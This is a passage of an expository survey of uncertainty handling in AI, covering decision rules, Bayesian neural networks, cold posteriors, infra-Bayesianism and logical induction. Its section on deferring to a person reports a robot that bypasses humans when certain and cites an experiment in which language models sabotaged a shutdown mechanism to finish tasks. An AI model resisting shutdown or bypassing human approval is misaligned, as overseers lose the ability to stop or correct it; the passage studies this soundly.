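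Cohen knew that decision analysis could make this trade-off by reducing all the costs and benefits to one number. He rejected that approach because a physician balances several criteria, and merging them makes a program harder to build, control and explain. The trade-offs then have to go into the control rules, where they are easy to overlook. *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* (2013) describes this problem in mechanical design, where expert systems' rules contain hidden assumptions about the user's attitude to risk, an attitude that can vary greatly from one manufacturing job to another.

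### Matching theories to tasks

Chandrasekaran and Tanner (1985), in *Uncertainty Handling in Expert Systems*, had already questioned whether "uncertainty handling" is a single kind of activity. They wanted a separate method for each general type of problem, and proposed one for classification. Their position was milder than Cohen's, since they kept formal theories of uncertainty and gave up only the search for a universal one.

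Saffiotti replied in *The treatment of uncertainty in AI* that control is a good approach to some tasks but should not be treated as the new best theory. A program that works alone may not need to represent uncertainty, but programs that cooperate with people or with each other do, because they have to explain how certain their conclusions are. This argument is stronger now that language models give millions of users statements of confidence along with their answers.

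Saffiotti and most of the commentators held that different tasks need different theories, a view that became known as the eclectic position. On this view, types of uncertainty have to be matched with the available techniques. The survey cites one rule for doing so from John Fox, a researcher at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. Fox recommended numerical methods where people have plenty of experience with a problem but understand it poorly, and knowledge-based methods where they understand it well but have little experience with it.

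Few other pairings were this definite, and Dominic Clark, who edited the commentaries, conceded that a full classification remained a goal. Experiments gave some support to the general idea. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) taught volunteers about an invented problem, then randomly assigned each of them one of six methods for building an expert system. Systems built with the methods of EMYCIN (MYCIN without its medical knowledge) and PROSPECTOR (a mineral-exploration program) were less accurate on certain types of problem. The eclectic position also creates a practical difficulty. A program that uses several theories has to pass results between them, but a possibility of 0.8 does not mean the same as a probability of 0.8.

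John Lemmer's commentary identified a more serious gap. Bayesians had a well-developed theory of decisions, but Lemmer knew of none based directly on belief functions. A program could hardly make even minor decisions automatically without such a theory, though it might manage if it only advised a person. In the same collection, however, Philippe Smets proposed a decision theory for belief functions.

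### One decision under several rules

The patient from the earlier example has flu, a cold or an allergy, and a test put 0.8 on "flu or cold" and 0.2 on the whole frame. Suppose the doctor can prescribe an antiviral drug, rest or an antihistamine. The table gives the utility of each choice, meaning how good the outcome would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Flu | Cold | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
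| Antiviral | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Rest | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Antihistamine | 30 | 50 | 90 |

A Bayesian chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities:

EU(action) = the sum of p(condition) × u(action, condition) over all conditions.

Smets wanted to keep beliefs as masses during reasoning and convert them to probabilities only when someone has to act. Beliefs need not follow the rules of probability, in this view, but bets must, because a person whose bets break those rules can end up with a set of bets that loses whatever happens. The conversion gives the pignistic probability from the earlier example, named after the Latin for a bet:

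BetP(A) = the sum of m(X) × |A ∩ X| / |X| over all focal sets X,

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. For this patient the result is 0.467 for flu, 0.467 for a cold and 0.067 for an allergy. A credal set instead gives each action a range of expected utilities, one for each distribution in the set.

| | Expected utility, pignistic | Lowest in the credal set | Highest in the credal set |
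|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral | 63.3 | 40 | 90 |
| Rest | 60.0 | 50 | 70 |
| Antihistamine | 43.3 | 30 | 58 |

The pignistic rule chooses the antiviral. The maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, chooses rest.

A third rule, maximality, rejects an action only if some other single action has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Rest beats the antihistamine by at least 10 points under all of them, so maximality rejects the antihistamine. The antiviral is 40 points better than rest under the distribution that makes flu certain, and 30 points worse under the one that makes a cold certain. The credal set contains both, so the two actions are incomparable. They are not tied, because raising every utility of rest by one point would break a tie in its favour but would leave the doctor still undecided here.

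A stricter rule, E-admissibility, keeps only actions that are best under at least one distribution. Suppose a compromise treatment has utilities of 62, 52 and 50. It does better than rest against flu and better than the antiviral against a cold, so maximality keeps it. E-admissibility rejects it because, under every distribution, either rest or the antiviral is better than the compromise.

Each of these rules has a serious weakness. The pignistic choice depends on how finely the frame is divided. Splitting "cold" into two viral colds, as before, lowers the probability of flu to 0.317. The antiviral then scores 55.8 and rest scores 63.2, so the doctor changes the prescription without learning anything new about the patient. Maximin and maximality do not have this problem. But maximin, which also underlies a recent theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, can ignore very large benefits.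 If the antiviral's utility against flu were 9,000 instead of 90, with the rest of the table unchanged, maximin would still choose rest, because the worst case would still be 40 for the antiviral and 50 for rest. Maximality avoids both mistakes here by leaving the choice open, but the doctor still has to choose a treatment.

The doctor could also order another test. In *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Reasoning*, a paper from the 1980s, Wellman and Heckerman (2013) call the choice between fixed actions a "one-shot decision". Physicians are rarely limited to one, because they can also question the patient, consult a colleague, read a journal or wait. Suppose a laboratory test would settle the diagnosis but lower every utility by 5 points. The doctor could then give the best treatment for each condition, with utilities of 85, 65 and 85 after the reduction. Testing raises the pignistic expected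 utility from 63.3 to 75.7 and the worst case from 50 to 65, so it is the better choice under both rules.

Maximality does not recommend the test, because the credal set contains a distribution on which the patient certainly has a cold, and testing then wastes 5 points. The rule allows the doctor to test, prescribe the antiviral or recommend rest, without ranking them. Reducing the loss from testing doesn't change this unless it falls to zero. Ignorance is usually a good reason to look for more information, but here it prevents maximality from recommending the test even when that loss is very small.

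### How much does a wide range of probabilities cost?

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) tested rules of this kind in a simulated betting game. The players watch a coin with an unknown bias and may bet on every fifth toss. The computer draws a ticket price t between 0 and 1 at random. A bet on heads wins 1 − t or loses t, a bet on tails wins t or loses 1 − t, and a player who abstains gets 0. The simulation covered five biases, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 bets for each.

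The standard Bayesian player, nicknamed Stan, starts as if he had already seen one head and one tail. After h heads in n tosses, his probability of heads is (h + 1) / (n + 2). The imprecise players start with a set of priors ranging from the equivalent of 1 head and 99 tails to 99 heads and 1 tail. Their probabilities of heads run from (h + 1) / (n + 100) to (h + 99) / (n + 100).

Suppose 24 of the first 25 tosses are heads and the ticket price is 0.55. Stan's probability of heads is 0.93, so he expects to gain 0.38 by betting on heads. The imprecise players have a range from 0.2 to 0.984, and their choices depend on the rule they follow:

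| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Give the best case three quarters of the weight and the worst case one quarter | Heads |
| Maximin | Abstain |
| Reject an action only if its best case is below another's worst case | Random choice among all three |
| Use the probability in the range that is closest to 0.5 | Tails |

Interval dominance, the rule in the third row, is weaker than maximality. It would even keep the antihistamine in the medical example, because the antihistamine's best value, 58, is higher than rest's worst value, 50.

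Among the imprecise players, those who favoured the best case earned the most on average, and the maximin players earned the least because they often gave up profitable bets. Players who chose at random whenever the ranges overlapped had net losses far more often than anyone else. Using Dempster's rule to revise beliefs narrowed the range only slightly, to between 0.206 and 0.976 in the example, and made almost no difference to profits. Radzvilas and colleagues call the underlying problem the Ambiguity Dilemma. A player with a wider set of priors represents ignorance better but takes longer to learn from evidence, and so makes worse decisions than Stan in the meantime.

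The simulation probably exaggerates the dilemma. The imprecise players learn slowly because each of their priors has the weight of 100 imaginary tosses, while Stan's has the weight of two. Priors ranging from 0.02 imaginary heads and 1.98 imaginary tails to the reverse would give the same initial range, from 0.01 to 0.99. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, that range would shrink to between 0.89 and 0.96, and all four rules in the table would bet on heads. But players with these priors react strongly to the first few tosses, since a single head raises their lowest probability from 0.01 to 0.34. The game also suits Stan because the tosses are independent and the bias never changes, as his model assumes. A credal set is more useful when nobody is sure of the model.

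### When should an agent search, ask or stop?

Today's AI agents, which browse the web, write software or deal with customers, are much closer to the programs Cohen wanted than to a diagnostic system. At each step an agent has to choose whether to search for more information, ask someone, act or stop, and a degree of belief does not settle that choice. Cohen was right about that, but his remedy works less well today, because a general-purpose agent meets too many situations for experts to write control rules for each one, the way the MUM team did for chest pain.

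A more general answer, from decision theory, is to search or ask if the expected benefit outweighs the effort and expense. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the example of an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. Suppose the product cost 10 euros, shipping costs the shop 2 euros and an inspection always reveals a false claim. Asking for the product is cheaper than refunding at once if the chance of a false claim is above 20%. Even a rough estimate of 5% or 50% is enough to choose between the two actions, but a range from 5% to 50% leaves them incomparable under maximality.

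The calculation needs a list of actions and a value for every outcome, and the older theories supply neither. Wellman and Heckerman argued that no theory of belief could support all the tasks around a decision, such as finding options, gathering information and explaining the result. They wanted a program to have other components that reason about its probabilities and utilities. They cite ONYX, a planning program that builds a manageable number of treatment plans from individual actions and then compares them by decision analysis. A language model can propose actions in a similar way. The values are harder to obtain, because an agent acts for people whose preferences it knows only in part.

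### Deferring to a person

Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot tries to do what a human prefers. The robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the proposal or switches the robot off. The researchers argue that an agent in this position is safe only if it is uncertain about what people want and allows for preferences that leave some options unranked.

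A simplified version shows how uncertainty affects whether the robot defers to the human. Suppose the robot thinks its proposal has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 6, because the human blocks the proposal whenever it is bad. If the human errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, still better than going ahead. But a robot that is certain the proposal is worth 10 expects 10 from going ahead and only 8 from deferring to the same human, so it bypasses the human.

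In the paper's model, too, a robot without uncertainty never gains by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 choices made by a human, some of them mistaken. The robot never deferred when it used only its single best estimate of the human's values. This result confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about how deployed agents behave.

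Uncertainty is necessary for deference in this setting, but not sufficient. If the human in the example is wrong half the time, deferring is worth only 1, and the uncertain robot goes ahead without asking. A penalty for asking has a similar effect. With a penalty of 3, the robot would still consult a human who is never wrong, but not one who is wrong 20% of the time. A company that penalises its agents for interrupting people may therefore be training them to avoid supervision.

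The argument for incomplete preferences starts with how developers train language models, which usually involves asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may find a blunt answer and a tactful one incomparable. If they have to choose, they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot treats the change as a mistake and, if it is certain of its own estimate, stops deferring to the person. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer that neither option is better, and they represent such a person with several utility functions instead of one.

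Letting people give that answer would make the data more accurate, but the claim that safety requires it is less convincing. By the paper's results, an uncertain robot can still choose to defer to someone whose answers are inconsistent. And once the robot has several utility functions, the paper proves only that no other action beats deferring to a rational human. There may also be no action that beats going ahead, just as maximality permitted the antiviral, rest and the test. The designers then have to add an instruction to defer whenever the robot's options are incomparable.

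Critics have also objected that agents should use sets of probabilities, called credal sets, when they lack the evidence for exact ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that learning with imprecise probabilities is a separate issue from representing incomplete preferences. Their robot learns in the ordinary Bayesian way, from a single prior over the human's utilities. The paper thus supports the decision rules developed for credal sets, but it does not show that agents need credal sets to represent their beliefs. Other critics reject the assumption that AI should maximise human preferences, but Benavoli and colleagues leave that debate to philosophers.

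Its third requirement concerns shutdown. In an experiment cited in the paper, several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order might not prevent this, because the value of enough unfinished tasks would exceed it. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict ranking, in which the agent compares actions first by whether they obey the order and considers the task only to break ties.

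Strict rankings are difficult to combine with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an absolute rule against killing would forbid a robot from driving to get coffee, since every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. That is reasonable when the order comes from a button. But an agent that must infer from an ambiguous message whether someone wants it to stop faces the same problem as the robot, because under a strict ranking even a tiny chance of disobeying outweighs any amount of useful work.

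## Bayesian inference when the model is a neural network or leaves out the truth

A neural network can learn from its training data by Bayes' rule, the way Benavoli and colleagues' robot used it to learn what a person wanted. The prior then has to cover the network's weights, which may number in the millions, and an expert has no opinion about what value any of them should have.

### A prior over weights

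Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. Write θ for the full list of weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) × p(θ) / p(D).

To predict the label y of a new input x, the program averages over the posterior:

p(y|x, D) = the average of p(y|x, θ) over sets of weights θ drawn from p(θ|D).

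The networks in the average can disagree, and the amount of disagreement is information that a single network lacks. Suppose that three networks drawn from the posterior each give a patient a flu probability of 0.5. Their predictions match, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the symptoms do not determine whether the patient has flu. For a patient unlike any in the data, the three might give 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The average is still 0.5, but the disagreement shows that the uncertainty is mostly epistemic.

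The difficulty starts with the prior over the weights, p(θ). A doctor who gives flu a prior of 0.6 in winter can point to the clinic's records, and a colleague can dispute the figure, but there are no such records for a network's weights. A weight does not even have a fixed role, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 16 neurons has about 2 × 10^13 such orderings.

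Most researchers therefore use a default prior, an independent bell curve centred on zero for every weight. This default can imply strong predictions that nobody intended. Take a single output neuron with 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and give each weight a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of about 32. After conversion to a probability, about 88% of the networks drawn from this prior give one answer or the other a probability above 99% before any data are used. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1/32 instead, almost none do. Medical knowledge does not help in choosing between the two standard deviations. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, rejects elaborate handmade priors on weights because nobody understands what they do.

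### Approximating the posterior

The term p(D) sums over every possible set of weights, which no computer can do for a large network. Researchers use four main kinds of approximation:

- **Variational inference** picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The common "mean-field" version gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of the others.
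- **The Laplace approximation** trains one network in the ordinary way and then fits a bell curve around the result. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse.
- **Deep ensembles** consist of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The program averages their predictions.
- **Sampling** moves through the space of weights in partly random steps, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

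Deep ensembles are simple and hard to outperform, although Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that these ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Some newer versions add a force that pushes the networks apart to keep them from all converging to the same solution.

Mean-field inference ignores correlations between weights, which distorts its uncertainty estimates in a predictable way. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights precisely but leave each weight uncertain. Each weight has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.99, so their sum has a variance of only 0.02. The closest mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of about 0.02, a fiftieth of the true value. It gives the sum a variance of about 0.04, twice the true value, so predictions that depend on the sum are less certain than they should be.

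### The cold-posterior effect

In 2020 an experiment made many researchers doubt the whole approach. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used careful sampling and found that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved a great deal when they "cooled" the posterior with a temperature T below 1:

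p_T(θ|D) is proportional to [p(D|θ) × p(θ)]^(1/T).

Setting T = 0.5 changes the posterior probabilities of two sets of weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. The formula counts the prior and every training example twice. Double counting is a mistake when Dempster's rule combines overlapping sources, but here it helped. Wenzel and colleagues asked "what is the use of more accurate approximations?" if the true posterior is poor.

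A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tests with a more accurate sampler that needed much more computation. On one of the original tasks, the posterior at T = 1 beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks. The paper attributed the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. When augmentation was turned off, the effect disappeared. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) showed that augmentation, the prior or curation could each produce the effect alone. Curation is the filtering that data sets go through before release, and its role is the easiest to understand. If several people had to agree on a label before an image entered the data set, the label is better evidence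 than one person's judgement, so it is reasonable to count it more than once.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect occurs only when the Bayesian model underfits, meaning it follows the data less closely than it should. *Priors Matter* (2025) also found the effect in agents that learn simple video games by trial and error, with lower temperatures clearly associated with higher scores.

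The most direct comparison of approximations is Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin's *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026). They trained image classifiers on three standard data sets without augmentation, combining seven approximate methods with up to four families of prior and lowering the temperature in steps from 1 to one ten-millionth. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold-posterior effect and had the worst results even at their best temperature. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Methods that train a group of networks and push them apart depended much less on temperature, and often matched or beat ordinary training.

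The example of the two weights suggests why mean-field methods perform better at temperatures below 1. A temperature of 0.5 halves every variance, which lowers the variance of the sum from 0.04 to the correct 0.02. This helps only with predictions that depend on the sum. The prediction for an unusual input might depend on the difference between the weights, whose true variance is 3.98. Mean-field inference estimates that variance as 0.04, and cooling lowers the estimate further, to 0.02.

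These results suggest that the 2020 finding reflects problems with the likelihoods, priors and approximations people use with Bayes' rule more than a failure of the rule itself. Cheng and colleagues also found that the choice of prior family hardly mattered, even between families that differ greatly in how often they allow very large weights. In an expert system, by contrast, the prior was where medical knowledge entered the program. Cheng and colleagues tested only simple priors with fixed settings, and ran each combination three times, so better-designed priors may still help.

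### The case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer argue that the field gave up on sampling too early. Once ordinary training has found a good starting point, they report, sampling takes about as long as the training did, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. They collected results from recent papers:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Rival method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11.2 million | Log probability of correct label, higher is better | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
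| Vision transformer (images) | 22 million | Log probability of correct label, higher is better | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network (images) | 73 million | Calibration error, lower is better | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 (text) | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting out-of-distribution data, 1 is perfect | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 (text) | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text, lower is better | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

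The vision transformer's typical probability for the correct label rises substantially, from about 37% to 46%, while its share of correct answers stays at 77%, as we would expect from a better account of uncertainty. The lower rows are weaker evidence for Bayesian inference as such, because the comparison there is with a single network, and averaging almost any group of decent networks tends to help. Sommer and Rügamer describe sampling as consistently equal or better, but the last row contradicts this.

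Sampling adds most of its computation after training, because each prediction requires running every sampled network. This can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one. Proponents hope to compress the samples into a smaller set, and for language models they suggest sampling only a small part of the weights. They concede that nobody can guarantee a sampler has explored a large network's posterior properly, and that the benefit for open-ended text is still unclear. The case for sampling is good when a classifier is of moderate size and its errors have serious consequences.

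### When every hypothesis is false

Even a perfectly computed posterior covers only the hypotheses someone put into the model. Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, but a program considers only two rates, 0.3 and 0.6, and starts with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes on average by

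0.45 × ln(2) + 0.55 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.3119 − 0.3078 ≈ 0.0041

per flip. After 5,000 flips the expected total is about 20.6, or odds of roughly 900 million to one in favour of a rate that is false.

The total has a standard deviation of about 44, so chance leads the program to favour 0.3 in nearly a third of runs. It gives 0.6 a probability of almost 1 after 2,250 heads, but gives 0.3 an equally high probability after 2,217. More than nine runs in ten end with over 99% probability on one of the two wrong answers. By 100,000 flips, the program favours 0.6 in about 98% of runs.

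Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses; it doesn't test whether the best of them fits the data. A statistician would check the fit and see at once that a rate of 0.6 predicts about 3,000 heads, not 2,250, a gap of more than 20 standard deviations. Defenders of single priors can also add hypotheses to the list. If the program had assigned a prior of one in a million to "some other fixed rate", with all rates equally likely, that hypothesis would have overtaken both others within a few hundred flips.

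This works as long as someone can describe the alternative. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a case where the list includes every fixed rate but not the coin's actual pattern. The coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. A program that starts by considering every fixed rate equally likely uses the same formula as Stan, the standard Bayesian player in the earlier betting game. However much data it sees, its probability of heads keeps swinging between about 2/3 at the end of each run of heads and about 1/3 at the end of each run of tails, so it favors the wrong side whenever a new, longer run begins.

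A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability. Gelb cites a theorem that if an agent has such a prior and follows a fixed policy, its predictions eventually match what it observes. But an agent in the real world can hardly have a grain of truth, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complicated. The same problem arises even between two players in a known game. Each may assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class often lies outside it, so at least one player's assumption is false.

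### Belief in something not on the list

Smets's proposal to leave conflict on the empty set, as a possible sign of a missing answer, is part of the transferable belief model, his version of belief-function theory. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013), a 1990s paper with a later online date, describes how mass moves when new information arrives. If the truth turns out not to lie in a set X, the mass on a set A moves to the part of A outside X. If all of A lies inside X, the mass moves to the empty set.

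The patient's test put 0.8 on "flu or cold" and 0.2 on the whole frame. Suppose reliable laboratory tests then rule out both flu and a cold. The 0.2 moves to allergy and the 0.8 to the empty set. The closed-world reading assumes the list of diagnoses is complete, so the program rescales and raises the belief in allergy to 1. Smets's *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (2013) distinguishes this from the open-world reading, under which the program leaves the 0.8 on the empty set. The doctor can then see that most of the evidence pointed to diagnoses that have been ruled out, and can start looking for a fourth condition.

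Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, uses conflicting evidence to measure how much a reasoner should fear the unforeseen. A detective with contradictory clues suspects that nobody has thought of the right explanation. Fioretti adds that the mass on the empty set shrinks to zero in the final scene of a detective story. Under the model's combination rule, this mass cannot shrink, because the empty set shares no elements with any other set, and each new source can only increase the mass. It falls only if the detective adds the new suspect to the frame and weighs the evidence again.

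Conflict can also arise when the truth is on the list. Suppose the coin's rate really is 0.6 and the program treats each flip as a separate source. A common method makes plausibility proportional to likelihood, so a head puts a mass of 0.5 on the rate 0.6, a tail puts about 0.43 on the rate 0.3, and the rest goes to the whole frame. Six heads and four tails match a rate of 0.6 exactly, yet without rescaling they leave 0.88 on the empty set. Mass there is a useful warning sign when a few sources each claim to be nearly certain, as Zadeh's doctors did, but many weak pieces of statistical evidence produce it whether or not the truth is missing from the list.

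### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing their theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Their introduction, *Infra-Bayesianism*, presents the theory as a solution to priors that leave out the truth. It still involves learning from a list of hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, in the simplest case a credal set, rather than a single distribution. A hypothesis counts as true if the real distribution is anywhere in its set.

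One such hypothesis might be "every even-numbered flip lands heads, and anything may happen on the others". Suppose it is true, and the odd-numbered flips land heads half the time, in a pattern too complicated for the agent to learn. A program that considers only fixed rates would settle on a 0.75 probability of heads for every flip. It would not pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if the next flip is heads, even before an even-numbered flip, which is certain to land heads. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the rule for even-numbered flips and buy the ticket on those, without any theory of the others.

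The agent chooses plans by maximin, the worst-case rule from the medical example. If it has several hypotheses, it can give them ordinary prior probabilities and average their worst cases. When every set contains a single distribution, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian planning.

Gelb uses a betting game to argue for this approach. Omega, a powerful predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely for each. Omega chooses which one to ask. A player who bets gains 1.1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.05. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's, so it asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right only when he would have answered both questions correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so his real expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 = −0.475.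 Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose, sees that the worst case is a loss, and declines to bet.

Bob's mistake was to leave out the possibility of a hostile questioner. A Bayesian who gave it a reasonable prior would also decline, or would at least stop after losing three rounds in four. The example is better evidence that sets are convenient, since Ingrid didn't have to work out how likely each kind of Omega was.

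Learning with sets of probability distributions requires a new update rule. Suppose an agent considers two distributions, P and Q. Under P a signal is red 90% of the time, and under Q it is green 90% of the time. If the signal is red, the agent may take a bet that pays 1 under P and loses 1 under Q. If it is green, the agent receives nothing under P and 10 under Q.

| | Value under P | Value under Q | Worst case |
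|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal: plan to bet on red | 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| Before the signal: plan not to bet | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| After red, ordinary updating: bet | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After red, ordinary updating: do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plans to bet if the result is red, but changes its mind when red occurs. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this. It keeps a scale for each distribution, here 0.9 for P and 0.1 for Q, and an offset for what the agent would have received on green, here 0 for P and 9 for Q. After red, betting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0 = 0.9 under P and 0.1 × (−1) + 9 = 8.9 under Q. These are the same values as before the result, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that its choice depends on a payment it can no longer receive.

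### What the guarantees cost

The theorems about infra-Bayesian learning mostly concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees only the result of its choice. In the version that Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced, each arm has a credal set that the agent does not know, and on every round an adversary picks a distribution from the set of the chosen arm. Regret over T rounds is

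R = T × V* − the expected total reward,

where V* is the reward that the best arm guarantees against the adversary. Kosoy proved upper and lower limits on regret for certain classes of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended such results to a wider range of problems, including simple forms of reinforcement learning.

Those results left open how long the agent would have to compute. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found an efficient learner for the case where the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls, and linear equations determine the average outcomes that each arm allows. The learner keeps a record of the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It picks the arm that looks best given that record, keeps playing it, and enlarges the record when the results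 do not fit. Each enlargement adds substantially to the record, so only a small number are possible. The learner may never discover the true hypothesis, but it does not need to know about outcomes that the adversary never uses.

Regret over T rounds grows as √T, apart from logarithmic and constant factors, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of about ten when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. The researchers first obtained T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T, the best possible rate. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. In another of their examples, learning is hard even though an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily find the best arm. The general problem of players who must have a grain of truth about one another is still open.

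The benchmark is also modest, because V* assumes an adversary even if there isn't one. An agent can have no regret in this sense and still miss most of the reward it could have earned. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and measures how much reward it gives up. The agent chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which was which. In a risky world, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. Regret in this experiment is measured against a player who knows the true world.

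| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds it had about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian, because it almost never used the better arm. The figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm is worth an average of 0.7 in a safe world and 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm is trapped will avoid it if the risky world has a probability above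 4%. The experiment shows that it is dangerous to dismiss a disaster as nearly impossible, but not that avoiding the danger requires a set of distributions, since a single cautious prior would be enough.

A harder objection is that useful hypotheses may be difficult to specify. A set still has to contain the truth, and it must also exclude enough possibilities to make some plans better than others. A set that allows anything to happen always contains the truth but gives no reason to choose one plan over another. Sceptics of infra-Bayesianism suspect that sets detailed enough to guide an agent in the real world would be about as hard to write down as complete descriptions. The coin with the predictable even flips shows that a useful set can sometimes be easier to write down than a complete description, but nobody has yet produced such sets for an open-ended task.

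### Beliefs about mathematics

Infra-Bayesianism gives up the assumption that some hypothesis describes the whole world. Probability theory also assumes that a person knows every logical consequence of what they believe, which no real reasoner does. If A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A, even if nobody has noticed the implication, and every theorem must have probability 1. The statement "the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7" is either provable or refutable, so its probability must be 1 or 0, but anyone who has not computed the digit would sensibly say 1/10.

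Belief functions and possibility theory have the same problem. In Saffiotti's Belief Base, for example, two sentences with the same meaning automatically share their mass, however long it would take to prove them equivalent. This assumption did little harm in MYCIN, whose chains of rules were short. It matters more for a program that writes proofs or checks software, because most of its uncertainty is about what follows from facts it already has.

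In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a theory called logical induction that drops the assumption. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. The traders are computer programs with limited time to calculate, and the prices are acceptable if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

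Suppose the market prices "A" at 0.3 and "A or B" at 0.2. A trader can buy "A or B", sell "A" and gain at least 0.1 whatever the truth is, so an acceptable market cannot keep making this mistake. A contradiction that takes a trillion steps to find can last much longer, because no fast trader has found it. Similarly, if the market kept charging 0.2 for "this digit of π is 7", a trader could profit by selling a share for every digit, since only about one in ten would pay out. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the price has to approach 0.1 and stay near it for digits that nobody has computed.

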